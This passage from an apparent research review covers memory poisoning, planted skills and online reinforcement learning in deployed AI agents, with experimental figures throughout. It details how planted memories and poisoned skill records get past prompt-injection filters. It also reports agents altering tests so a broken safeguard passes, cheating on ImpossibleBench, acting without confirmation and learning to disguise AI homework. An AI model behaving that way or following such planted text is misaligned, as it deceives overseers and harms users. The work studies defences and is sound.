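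For their next experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each had a history of past actions, now with feedback on them, followed by a new request. In a medical case about a patient with a gunshot wound, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing, the kind of response that had received good feedback in its history. None of the seven models gave an unsafe answer without the history. With it, 71.8% of answers were unsafe on average, and 51.4% were still unsafe when the models were given the instruction to treat memories as references.

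In the medical case the agent did too little, so a bias towards action does not explain its failure. It repeated what had earned good ratings from patients with different problems. Shao and colleagues call this deployment-time reward hacking, where the agent pursues the sign of success at the expense of what the user or the business needs. They wrote the histories to encourage this shortcut, so the 71.8% measures how readily models follow a misleading pattern, not how often such a pattern would arise on its own.

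The pattern did arise in one simulation, in which an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B served simulated customers for 100 rounds. Shao and colleagues gave it the same kind of test, with ten questions, every ten rounds. Its safety held steady and then collapsed at round 60. This was the service agent whose weakness the refund agent shares, and according to the logs, it had received its high rating for an unreasonable refund shortly before the collapse. When the researchers trained models' weights instead, safety declined gradually. A single run with ten questions cannot show how common sudden collapses are, but it shows that an agent can pass a safety test at round 50 and fail it at round 60.

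Agents can also reuse their own tools unsafely. In 25 pairs of tasks, the agent first wrote a tool for a harmless job, such as unpacking an archive. It then received a similar job with a hidden danger, such as an archive that someone might have tampered with. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. Sometimes the tool had a security flaw, and sometimes it was sound but the agent skipped a check the new job required. Another agent wrote a tool to find personal details in customer data and later reused it on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes that could still identify patients.

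The workflow experiment started from an agent that was already unsafe. An optimisation program revised the order of model calls over 20 rounds to improve the agent's score on programming exercises. The winning design generated three solutions independently and had a model choose among them. On harmful coding requests, the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6% and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The choosing step could favour the most detailed solution, which may be the most harmful one when the request is harmful, even though the design itself looks harmless.

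### Results on newer models

Most of these models are now old. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) repeated the 40-case memory experiment with 11 newer models. The two research teams overlap and the cases have the same design, so the repeat is a better test of whether the effect persists in newer models than of whether it holds in other settings.

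In customer service, ten of the 11 models gave unsafe answers in at most 10% of cases without the misleading history. With it, the same ten did so in 90% or 100% of cases. GPT-5.2 went from 0% to 100%. The effect was weaker in finance, where GPT-5.2 stayed at 0%. In sales, the same ten models gave unsafe answers in 40% to 80% of cases before any experience, so less of the final figure is due to memory. Each field had only ten cases, and a single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the answers.

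The eleventh model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning, scored 0% in all four fields before and after. Harmless experience did make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less safe in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, so resistance to misleading ratings does not guarantee resistance to execution bias. Reminding the models to be careful lowered GPT-5.2's score from 100% to 0% in sales but left it at 100% in customer service, and it made two other models worse in sales.

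Liu and colleagues also tested tool reuse. Between 24% and 56% of the second tasks ended unsafely, compared with none before the agents began storing tools. This comparison is limited because the measure counts only unsafe reuse of a stored tool. An agent that wrote a new tool each time might make the same mistakes and still score zero.

Another experiment in the same report found no harm from experience. OpenClaw agents spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and some rewrote the file that holds their standing instructions. Liu and colleagues gave one of these rewritten files to agents built on four models and tried 30 prompt injections on each. The attacks succeeded less often than before on all four, and the success rate for Qwen3-32B fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. About a quarter of the posts in a random sample concerned safety or attacks, so these agents had read many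 warnings that a memory of completed tasks would lack.

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, November 2026) provides the strongest evidence on recent models. In the first experiment, an agent did a minor chore, such as deleting a scratch file, and the user told it not to keep asking for confirmation. The agent wrote itself a note, which it received in a new session along with a high-stakes task in which it should have checked with the user. After one such chore, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the user did not want to be asked for confirmation. With that note, it sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account in all ten attempts. Without the note, it raised the problem every time.

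The second experiment used software tests. The agent repaired ten outdated tests for programs that worked correctly, and wrote notes on what it had learned. It then faced a correct test that failed because a safeguard was broken, such as a permission check that gave strangers administrator rights. The right response was to leave the test alone and report the fault.

| Model | Acted without checking (everyday tasks): no memory → own note | Altered the test so it missed the fault: no memory → own notes |
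|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0% → 79% | 11% → 78% |
| Opus 4.7 | 1% → 58% | 12% → 77% |
| Sonnet 5 | 11% → 39% | 3% → 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% → 16% | 5% → 41% |
| Fable 5 | 1% → 5% | 0% → 5% |

GPT-5.6 also became less safe with its own notes in both experiments. Fable 5, the strongest Claude model in the comparison, was barely affected. But in the second experiment, a safety filter ended 39% of the sessions in which it had notes, and Liang and colleagues counted those sessions as safe. On ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74% and Fable 5's from 18% to 19%. Among the runs that finished, though, Fable 5's rate rose from 22% to 34%.

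Fable 5 was more easily misled in other ways. When a user had complained about feedback that missed errors, the agent noted that the user preferred strict criticism. With such notes, Fable 5 reported flaws in 54% of sound arguments, compared with at most 4% without them. Notes about users who had asked for kindness made it miss more of the fallacies in users' arguments.

Neither mistake involves too much action, so execution bias is at best part of the explanation. Liang and colleagues propose the broader explanation that the agent keeps a lesson but loses track of the situation in which it was valid. This can happen when the agent writes the note, and 93% of the permission notes they rated were broader than what the user had said. It can also happen when the agent uses the note, since notes that read as fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions in 79% of runs, compared with 86% for the broadest.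 Even raw transcripts of the chores made some models less careful.

Liang and colleagues deliberately chose tasks where the notes did not apply and put each note straight into the agent's input. A deployed agent has to retrieve a note from among many others before it can misapply it, and nobody has yet measured how often that happens with real users.

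## Planted memories and skills

An agent's notes from honest work can mislead it, and an attacker can also plant false ones. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that gets an agent to send invoices to the wrong address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one that stores the false instruction as its user's preference could also leak every later invoice, long after the email has dropped out of its input.

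The delay also makes the attack harder to notice. By the time the refund agent acts on a planted note, the hostile message is gone, the agent is serving an honest customer, and the note looks like anything else the agent has learned. A filter on incoming messages will find nothing wrong with that conversation.

### Three conditions for harm

Dash and colleagues set out three conditions for a successful attack. Something has to make the agent write to its memory, the attacker has to control what it writes, and the agent has to retrieve the item later and let it influence what it does. If we count the first two together as a successful write, the chance of harm is a product:

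P(harm) = P(write) × P(retrieval, given the write) × P(use, given retrieval)

A high rate at one stage may therefore mean little. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured the stages separately on six models, with an attacker who controlled only a document that the user showed to the assistant. When the planted memory was meant to change how the agent used its tools, GPT-5.5 stored it in 91.5% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6.5%. To test the later stages, the researchers inserted the memories themselves. If a new request concerned the same subject, the system retrieved the memory at least 94% of the time, and the models then acted on it in 60% to 89% of cases. The 60% rate was for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely stored a planted memory but usually acted on one that was already there.

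Measured from start to finish, these attacks succeeded in 3% to 66% of cases on related requests, depending on the model, and in at most 5% on unrelated ones. Pulipaka and colleagues also compared their attack with an older one, but the older attack worked at most 4% of the time on the GPT and Claude models, so beating it there is not very informative. GPT-5.5 stored fewer planted memories when it ran in a set-up modelled on Claude's or Gemini's, so part of the weakness lies in how a product presents documents and memory to the model.

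### What the attacker can reach

The studies differ in how much access they give the attacker. Pulipaka, Dash, Yang and their colleagues give the least. Their attackers can place content where the agent will read it, such as in a web page, an email or a tool result, but can't access the agent's memory directly or speak as the user.

In *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study someone who contributes task records to a shared pool that a system uses to write skills for everyone. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) consider an ordinary user of a health-records agent with a memory that all the staff share.

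Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, make the assumptions most generous to the attacker. They sent the agent requests to edit its own files over the kind of chat channel its owner uses to give it orders, and they assumed that harmful skills were already installed. An outsider would first have to get into that channel or persuade the owner to install the skill. That obstacle matters less for an agent like the shop's, because strangers talk to it directly all day.

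### Nine weaknesses and two agents

Dash and colleagues trace the problem to nine weaknesses, which affect different routes into memory.

| Level | Weakness | Routes affected |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It cannot reliably tell instructions from information | Explicit instruction |
| Model | It loses track of which source a statement came from | Standing policy, compaction |
| Prompt | The rules on what to save are vague | Standing policy |
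| Prompt | Summaries do not separate trusted from untrusted sources | Compaction |
| System | Nothing checks an item between the decision to save it and the write | All except skill writing |
| System | All sources share one input, so any of them can influence what the agent saves | All except skill writing |
| System | Outside text can influence when the system makes a summary | Compaction |
| System | Nothing inspects a new skill | Skill writing |
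| System | Self-revision can build on a bad step | Skill writing |

Five of the nine are in the system around the model, so a better model would not remove them.

Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 test cases on Hermes and OpenClaw with default settings. Both agents used GPT-OSS-120B. On average, the planted content reached memory in 50% of cases. In 41% of those cases, it influenced a later session.

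These averages combine very different results for the two agents. Hermes stored the planted content in 67% of cases, and 65% of the stored items had an effect later. For OpenClaw, the figures were 34% and 17%. The headline figure of about half counts only successful writes, so it doesn't measure harm. Multiplying the storage rate by the later-effect rate for each type of attack, and then averaging, gives an overall success rate of about 43% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw.

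Much of the difference arises because Hermes saves more freely than OpenClaw and always loads its memory. The difference was largest for false statements that looked like ordinary facts. Hermes stored 64.5% of these and OpenClaw stored 8.3%.

Both agents ran on the same model, so other models might give different rates. In the email, Slack and web tasks, the researchers pasted the hostile content into the agent's input and labeled it as untrusted. The label may have made the agent more careful, but pasting the content guaranteed that the agent saw it, so the measured rates could be too high or too low.

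### Why prompt-injection filters leave gaps

Dash and colleagues also tried four existing defences against prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, uses a large language model to inspect the input. It caught 68% of the attacks overall and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. It caught 84% of the attacks with recognisable patterns, such as commands, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary content.

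Training filters on examples of memory poisoning helped little. PIGuard improved from 38% to 48%, but its false alarm rate rose from 0.3% to 5.3%. PromptArmor got slightly worse after adaptation.

Suppose the refund agent reads a document saying that kettles no longer need a receipt. The sentence contains no command and may be true of another shop. It is wrong only because this shop has a different policy, which a general filter has no access to. Dash and colleagues therefore recommend checking each proposed memory, when it is written, against what the agent is authorized to store and do. They also recommend narrower rules on what to save and a record of each item's source.

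Warnings in the system prompt work just as unevenly. Pulipaka and colleagues told models not to form memories from instructions in outside content. The best version of this warning cut the rate of planted memories to zero on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and to 6.2% on Kimi-K2.6. An attack adapted to the warning raised the rate on Kimi-K2.6 to 64.6%.

### Planted steps that gain support

An attacker can get a bad step into a skill without editing the skill directly, by supplying some of the records used to revise it. Chen, Jiang and colleagues tested this on SkillClaw, a system that pools sessions from many users and revises shared skills. When the attacker supplied three of the 30 records in a batch, the revised skill contained the planted behaviour in 91% of 600 trials. On a second system, Trace2Skill, the rate was 61.5%.

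Repetition accounted for most of the difference. In a smaller test, one bad record among 30 succeeded in 5 of 25 trials, two succeeded in 21, and three succeeded in all 25. A system that learns skills should ignore accidents and keep what recurs, but here the attacker makes the bad records recur. These rates describe only the text of the skills. Chen, Jiang and colleagues did not run the skills, and they had switched off SkillClaw's optional quality checks.

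Once a bad step is in a skill, self-revision may entrench it. Suppose the refund agent's skill for damage claims now includes a step that sends the customer's details to an outside address. The refund still goes through without an error. According to Dash and colleagues, Hermes counts every step that ran without an error as validated and builds its next revision around it. After a few dozen claims, the skill might have a later step that uses the reply from that address, so deleting the bad step would also break the procedure.

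The same can happen in a shared pool. Agents that follow the planted skill produce new records that contain the bad step, and these records look like independent support for the skill.

Neither group measured this loop. The SkillClaw experiments stop after one revision, and Dash and colleagues checked one write and one later session. The argument is still plausible, because task success is the only signal and the bad step doesn't reduce it. It also has some support from the experiment in which 100 rounds of revision made skills less safe without any attacker.

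### Approval and file protection

Lin and colleagues compared Hermes and OpenClaw on 40 attack scenarios, running each three times with GPT-5. In Hermes, a security scanner inspects skills that come from outside, but by default it does not inspect skills that Hermes writes from its own experience. All 40 test items persisted on the self-learning route, and the scanner stopped one on the external route. OpenClaw held all 40 as proposals until the user approved them.

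This evidence is weaker than it appears. An attack counted as successful once a skill file was on the disk, whether or not the file did harm. Some scenarios also involve no outsider. In one, a user talks in confidence about stress at work, and Hermes turns the conversation into a skill that tracks emotional states, which is a serious privacy failure but not an attack. OpenClaw's perfect score assumes that the user would reject every proposal. According to the paper's conclusion, the scanner blocked five of eight items, but this contradicts the results, so the scanner's true block rate is uncertain. The finding about the unscanned route is stronger because it follows from Hermes's default settings.

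OpenClaw did much worse in the field study. Wang, Tu and colleagues connected a live copy to Gmail, local files and the payment service Stripe in test mode. They defined 12 harmful outcomes, such as issuing refunds without review or sending a medical record to a stranger. The table shows how often the agent went ahead without asking for confirmation. The identity files hold the agent's persona, its owner's profile and its operating rules.

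| What was planted | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| False memory | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% |
| False entry in identity files | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% |
| Harmful skill | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% |

Averaged over the models, the rate rose from 24.6% to between 64% and 74%. In half of the false-memory cases, the false claim came within the same conversation, so that row only partly measures lasting memory.

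The last row combines two different results. Opus 4.6 followed harmful written instructions in a skill in 3.3% of cases, but it ran harmful scripts every time. Most of the models run a skill's code without reading it, so better judgement doesn't help them. Wang and colleagues conclude that code needs safeguards outside the model, such as an isolated environment or a person's approval.

OpenClaw's results varied across three studies that tested it in different ways. It blocked every new skill that Lin and colleagues proposed, all of which needed approval. It stored a third of the false memories that Dash and colleagues hid in outside content. It accepted most of the direct requests that Wang and colleagues made, but an agent is supposed to remember what its owner asks it to.

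Wang and colleagues then added a rule that the agent must show its owner any lasting change to its files and wait for approval. Planted writes fell from 87% to 5%, but legitimate updates fell from 100% to between 0.5% and 13.2%, depending on the model. The researchers see this as a fundamental trade-off between learning and safety. However, the figures seem to count only what the agent wrote before anyone had approved it, and an update awaiting approval can still go through. The main drawback may be the time the owner spends reviewing changes, and an owner who approves everything without reading it gets no protection.

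The researchers also tested a safety checklist in the form of a skill. When they loaded it at the start of each session, it cut the success rate of false memories on Sonnet 4.5 from 89.2% to 17.5%. Installing it without loading it left the rate at 71.7%, because the agent did not open the checklist by itself. A safety check should therefore not depend on the agent's decision to use it.

### Planted items in a full memory

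Many attacks look strongest when the memory is nearly empty. Sunil and colleagues repeated an earlier attack that makes a health-records agent look up the wrong patient. It succeeded in 62% of attempts with GPT-4o-mini and an empty memory, but in under 7% when the memory held six legitimate entries, two of them about the patient in question. The test used small, older models and a single pair of patients, so the size of the drop may differ in other settings. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) raises a similar objection to another attack, which worked only if the agent stored the same item hundreds of times. Removing duplicates would stop it.

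MemoryDojo tests this with newer models and much longer histories. Yang and colleagues put hostile text into one tool result, let the agent continue with ordinary tasks, and followed the text through five memory systems. The benchmark contains 155 sequences of sessions. The first three columns of figures below are for an agent built on GPT-5.6 Luna, tested with hostile text that an automatic procedure had made more effective.

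| Memory system | Stored the text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks it changed | Later tasks it changed, after about 50 harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.9% | 93.4% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 30.6% | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 95.7% | 72.2% | 46.3% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 77.4% | 71.7% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 98.9% | 92.8% | 29.8% | 5.3% |

Nearly all the systems stored the text, so the differences between them arise mostly after storage. In one run the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored the text word for word but returned only extracted facts, which did not include the text.

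The runs in the last column also mixed four kinds of work, which lowers the rates by itself. But the earlier sessions lowered them too. With Letta, the text changed about 15% of later tasks in mixed runs without the earlier sessions, and none in mixed runs that included them.

An attack that rarely changes any single task can still change at least one over many tasks. With Memora and a long history, the attack changed at least one later task in 45% of runs. A refund agent that handles hundreds of cases a day would have many chances to act on a planted note.

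The planted text also spread. When an agent retrieves the text and acts on it, the record of that session may contain it again, and the memory then stores a second copy. In the runs with the more effective text, such copies were present in 37% to 63% of the tasks where planted content was retrieved, depending on the memory system, so deleting the original note would often have left copies behind. Yang and colleagues tested no defences.

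### Attempts outside the laboratory

Real attackers have planted skills. Wang and colleagues cite two reports of malicious skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for OpenClaw users. In one of the reports, the security company Koi Security counted 341 malicious skills. These skills reach an agent when somebody installs them, not through the agent's own experience.

There is evidence that live products are vulnerable to planted memories. Pulipaka and colleagues planted 24 of 25 false memories through the public web versions of both ChatGPT and Claude. They chose attacks that had worked in their earlier tests, so this result doesn't measure how often attacks succeed in general.

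The clearest case of outsiders trying to plant memories in real users' assistants comes from companies promoting themselves. Microsoft (2026) found more than 50 different hidden prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking the button also submits a request that the assistant remember the company favourably, so that it will recommend the company later. Microsoft counted these attempts but not how many assistants changed their recommendations. Because the request arrives as part of the user's own prompt, an outsider can sometimes reach the owner's channel without breaking into anything. This makes the access that Wang and colleagues assumed for planted memories more plausible.

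## Training the model on its own deployment

Planted notes and skills leave the model's weights unchanged, but the shop's nightly training on the day's best-rated conversations changes them. Training on the best conversations is a simple form of reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn high rewards. When people supply the feedback and the model keeps training on new feedback about its current version, the process is called online reinforcement learning from human feedback (online RLHF).

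### From conversations to new weights

In each round, the operator collects recent conversations, along with what the users did next. A program converts these reactions into rewards. For the refund agent, five stars might count as +1 and one star as −1, while an unrated conversation needs a substitute, such as whether the customer wrote again to complain. A training program then uses the rewards to compute a small change to the weights. The operator evaluates the changed model and, if it passes, deploys it to produce the conversations for the next round.

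The change to the weights usually follows the policy gradient, the direction that raises the average reward fastest:

∇J = E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here x is what the model reads, y is its output, r is the reward, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives y. The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction to move the weights to make y more likely. The formula multiplies this direction by the reward and averages over many conversations (E stands for the average). If paying late refunds earns five stars, the update makes paying them more likely, regardless of the shop's policy.

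The average is over outputs of the current model. After an update, the old conversations come from a slightly different model, so the estimate is no longer exact. The need for data from the current model, which researchers call "on-policy" data, is a reason to redeploy quickly, but doing so leaves less time for evaluation.

### Reward minus distance

Reward alone gives the training program no reason to preserve anything else about the model. Many systems therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is typically a copy saved before the training began:

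J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward, averaged over users' conversations and the model's outputs. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the outputs of the new model π differ from those of the reference π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the new model's outputs. It is zero if the two models give every output with the same probability, and it grows as the new model favours outputs that the reference rarely gave. If the reference paid 10% of late refunds and the new model pays 20%, the divergence on those cases is about 0.044.

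β sets the price of that distance. Suppose paying a late refund earns a reward of 1, declining earns 0, and the reference pays 10% of the time. The best policy under this objective multiplies the odds of paying by e^(1/β). With β = 1, the refund agent ends up paying 23% of late refunds. With β = 0.2 it pays 94%, and with β = 0.01 practically all of them. A real training run may stop well before it reaches this optimum, but the penalty is only a price, and a large enough reward can outweigh it.

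The distance is also harder to measure than the formula suggests. Nobody can sum over every possible output, so training programs estimate the distance from samples. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by the research team at Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, reports that a common estimator works well while the two models are close but becomes extremely noisy as they move apart. When training its own model, the team therefore used a simpler estimator, the logarithm of the probability ratio.

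### Cursor's five-hour loop

Tab, a small model that suggests a programmer's next edit, was the first model Cursor trained on live use. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has plenty of data on which suggestions people accept. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average. The model therefore earns the most reward on average by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

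Releasing a version of Tab and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes and usage stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all the improvement came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions.

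In 2026 Cursor applied a similar method to Composer, a model that does whole programming tasks as an agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process. Software on the user's side records how people respond to the agent's work. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions, converts them into rewards, and uses the rewards to adjust all the model's weights. It then runs the new version through its evaluations and deploys it if there are no significant regressions. Each cycle takes about five hours, so users can get a new version several times a day.

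The main argument for training on live use is that real users are hard to imitate. Cursor also trains its models in simulated programming environments, but Jackson and colleagues point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, said that the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one and then tries tricks that earn more reward there. Live training avoids this problem, but the evaluation before each release may still have it, since a model that recognises a simulation might also recognise a test.

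Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in A/B tests, in which different users get different versions.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the user's code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, but Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or error margins, and they don't state whether the percentages are relative. The measures also have little to do with safety. If the model became more willing to write malicious code, a user who wanted such code would keep it and have no reason to complain, so the first two measures would stay the same or improve.

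The evaluation before release might catch such a change, but only if it includes suitable tests. Jackson and colleagues name one of the test suites, CursorBench, a set of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. For Composer 2, Cursor added tests of how the model handles ambiguous requests, follows instructions and responds to interruptions, and whether it refrains from editing code when the user has only asked a question. These added tests are useful for checking an agent's conduct, but they don't test whether it refuses harmful requests.

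Jackson and colleagues think that live training itself protects against a badly designed reward, because real users notice when a model stops being useful. This protection works best where users want the right thing and can recognise it. It did not stop Composer from learning ways around its reward, and in 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update that was sycophantic partly because its training included user ratings.

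The loop also depends on users reacting quickly. Composer currently gets most of its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work alone for hours, so users would judge a complete result instead of a single edit. That feedback would be clearer but less frequent, and more of it would concern a version that Cursor had already replaced.

Cursor has since become part of SpaceX, and the product was renamed Grok Build at the end of November 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). It is unclear whether the five-hour loop continues under the new owner.

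### Learning from the next message

Cursor's loop needs a very large number of users. In *OpenClaw-RL*, published in March, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to train personal agents on their own deployment with only a few users. Their system learns from whatever follows each action, such as the user's reply or a tool's output.

A judge model first votes several times on whether the action was good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0), and the majority becomes the reward. If the refund agent declines a claim and an employee replies, "You should have checked the delivery photo first", the reward is −1. The reply also contains advice that a single number can't convey, so the judge condenses it into a hint. The system adds the hint to the agent's input and calculates how likely the agent would then have been to write each word of its original response. Training moves the agent's probabilities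 without the hint towards those with it. After enough corrections, the agent should check the photo without a reminder.

Many replies contain no usable advice ("thanks, looks good"), so the system combines both signals. In the tests with personal agents, it updated the model after every 16 samples.

Wang and colleagues tested it with simulated users who shared a small model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking. A student wanted homework answers that did not look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The researchers counted how many sessions passed before the agent's first response satisfied a user's preference three times in a row.

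| Method | Sessions needed, all users trained together | Sessions needed, each user separately |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw-RL, both signals | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| OpenClaw-RL, reward only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| OpenClaw-RL, hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (stored text) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (stored text) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Weight training clearly beat the text memories only when all three users trained one model. For the student alone, weight training took 19.2 sessions and Mem0 took 13.4. Wang and colleagues suggest that the three preferences are related, so progress on one helps with the others. Users with conflicting preferences might not see this benefit. The preferences were also simple style choices that were easy to check by looking for bold text or counting words. The test was small, with five runs using simulated users.

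The student's preference also illustrates a safety problem. The agent learned to help a student disguise AI-written homework, which counted as a success in the experiment. The system learns what the user wants without checking whether the agent should provide it. With shared weights, the same training also changes the model that serves the teaching assistant and the teacher. The system's four main components host the environment, judge the actions, train the model and serve it to users, but none is an acceptance test like Cursor's evaluation.

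### How training can remove safety

Catastrophic forgetting is the damage that new training does to old abilities. It happens because many behaviours share the same weights, and training changes those weights in whatever way improves results on the new data. If that data contains no examples of an old behaviour, the reward does not penalise changes that damage it.

Refusals are especially vulnerable to this because a day's conversations, like a memory of harmless tasks, may contain hardly any refusals. Training that rewards completed tasks may also directly discourage them. Shao and colleagues suggest that refusals are also vulnerable because developers add safety training late and its effect on a model can be shallow.

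Self-training experiments by Shao and colleagues show how much less safe a model can become without seeing any harmful material. The researchers tested four models before and after training with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model improves its reasoning by inventing and solving programming tasks while a program checks its answers. The first three columns of figures below show the share of safe responses to harmful requests, and the last shows how often the model refused to write malicious code.

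| Model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | not tested |
| Base, 14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | not tested |
| Coder, 7B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coder, 14B | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

All 14 figures fell. The losses on general harmful requests were moderate, between 2.7 and 11.6 points, but the coding models almost stopped refusing to write malicious code, possibly because training on programming tasks taught them to answer requests for code with code. None of the four models was very safe to begin with, so we can't tell from these results how a model with strong safety training would fare.

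AgentGen is a closer match to a deployed agent. It trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which had already had safety training, on planning tasks in environments generated by a language model. This agent also became less safe on the 2,000 cases of Agent-SafetyBench.

SEAgent operates a computer by mouse and keyboard and trains on tasks that become harder as it improves. After training, its rate of unsafe completions on 140 risky tasks from the RiOSWorld benchmark rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. For phishing websites, it rose from 18.2% to 71.4%. Some of the increase could come from competence, since an agent that gets better at using a computer will also complete more unsafe tasks. But Shao and colleagues also measured how often the agent intended to do the unsafe thing, and that rate rose in most categories too. The original agent explicitly refused harmful instructions, but after training it started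 work on a request to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers.

In all these experiments, the models trained on tasks that they or other models had generated, not on conversations with users. Real conversations are more varied and occasionally include harmful requests, so the losses in a loop like Cursor's could be smaller or larger.

### Keeping the old behaviour

The most direct remedy is replay, which means mixing old training material into each new round. The shop could train its agent on each night's conversations plus a few hundred requests it should refuse. Replaying the old answers too would bring back the problem of data from an earlier model, so the shop can replay only the requests, let the current model answer them, and reward it for correct refusals.

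The replayed material must also include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Otherwise the model could learn to refuse too much, as Zhao and colleagues' agents did when their memories held refusals. Replay protects only the behaviours its examples cover, so someone has to anticipate which ones the model might lose.

Another approach penalises changes to the weights that matter most for old behaviour. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation, which researchers at DeepMind introduced in 2017. Training minimises

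L(w) = L_new(w) + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

L_new is the error on the new task, wᵢ is the current value of weight i, and wᵢ* is its value before the new training. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, measures how strongly the model's outputs on the old task depend on that weight. The penalty for changing a weight grows with Fᵢ, so weights with an Fᵢ near zero can change freely to fit the new task. λ sets the strength of the whole penalty.

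For small changes, the elastic weight consolidation penalty, ½ Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)², approximates the KL divergence between the old and new models on the old task. It therefore resembles the KL penalty in the reinforcement learning objective, but that penalty compares the models on today's conversations, whereas elastic weight consolidation can compare them on harmful requests even if nobody made one today.

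This method takes a lot of storage for large models, because the operator has to keep Fᵢ and wᵢ* for every weight. The model behind Composer 2 has 1.04 trillion weights, so the operator would have to store about two trillion additional numbers. The approximation also gets worse as the weights move further from their old values.

Reinforcement learning may already leave many weights unchanged. In the interview for Sequoia Capital, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the company that ran Composer's inference, said that the difference after a training step might be 20 times smaller than the full model. Small differences are easier to send between data centres, but they are not evidence of safety, because changing a few weights can still alter an important behaviour.

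Training only a separate add-on, called an adapter, leaves the original weights fixed, so removing the adapter restores the tested model exactly. This makes forgetting reversible but does not prevent it, since an adapter can override refusals while it is loaded. Separation can also slow learning. OpenClaw-RL needed about 50% more sessions when each user trained a separate model, although that experiment did not involve adapters. Separate adapters may still be worthwhile where clients differ. They would suit the versions of Composer that Cursor is exploring for particular organisations.

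An operator can also repeat the safety training after each round. Some developers would add character training, which reinforces general traits such as honesty instead of particular refusals, in the hope that these traits carry over to situations the examples did not cover. Shao and colleagues tested a short phase of safety training on the smaller Absolute-Zero base model. Its share of safe responses to 400 HarmBench requests had dropped from 64.0% to 59.5%, a loss of 18 responses, and the safety training raised it to 62.75%, a gain of 13.

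That is a partial recovery in one small model, and with so few responses, chance may account for some of it. In a continuing loop, small losses left after each repair could add up. Every repair also updates the weights again, so the repaired model needs its own evaluation.

### A reference that moves

The KL penalty limits drift only if the reference model stays fixed. If developers replace the reference with the latest version after each round, each version has to stay close only to its immediate predecessor. They may still want to do this in a loop that runs for months, because the old reference gradually becomes worse than the newer models and the penalty holds the new ones back.

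Suppose the shop rejects any update whose KL divergence from the previous version exceeds 0.001 on requests for late refunds. Pinsker's inequality converts this into a limit on behaviour. If two models have a divergence of KL, the probability of any output, or any group of outputs, differs between them by at most

√(KL / 2) = √0.0005 ≈ 0.022

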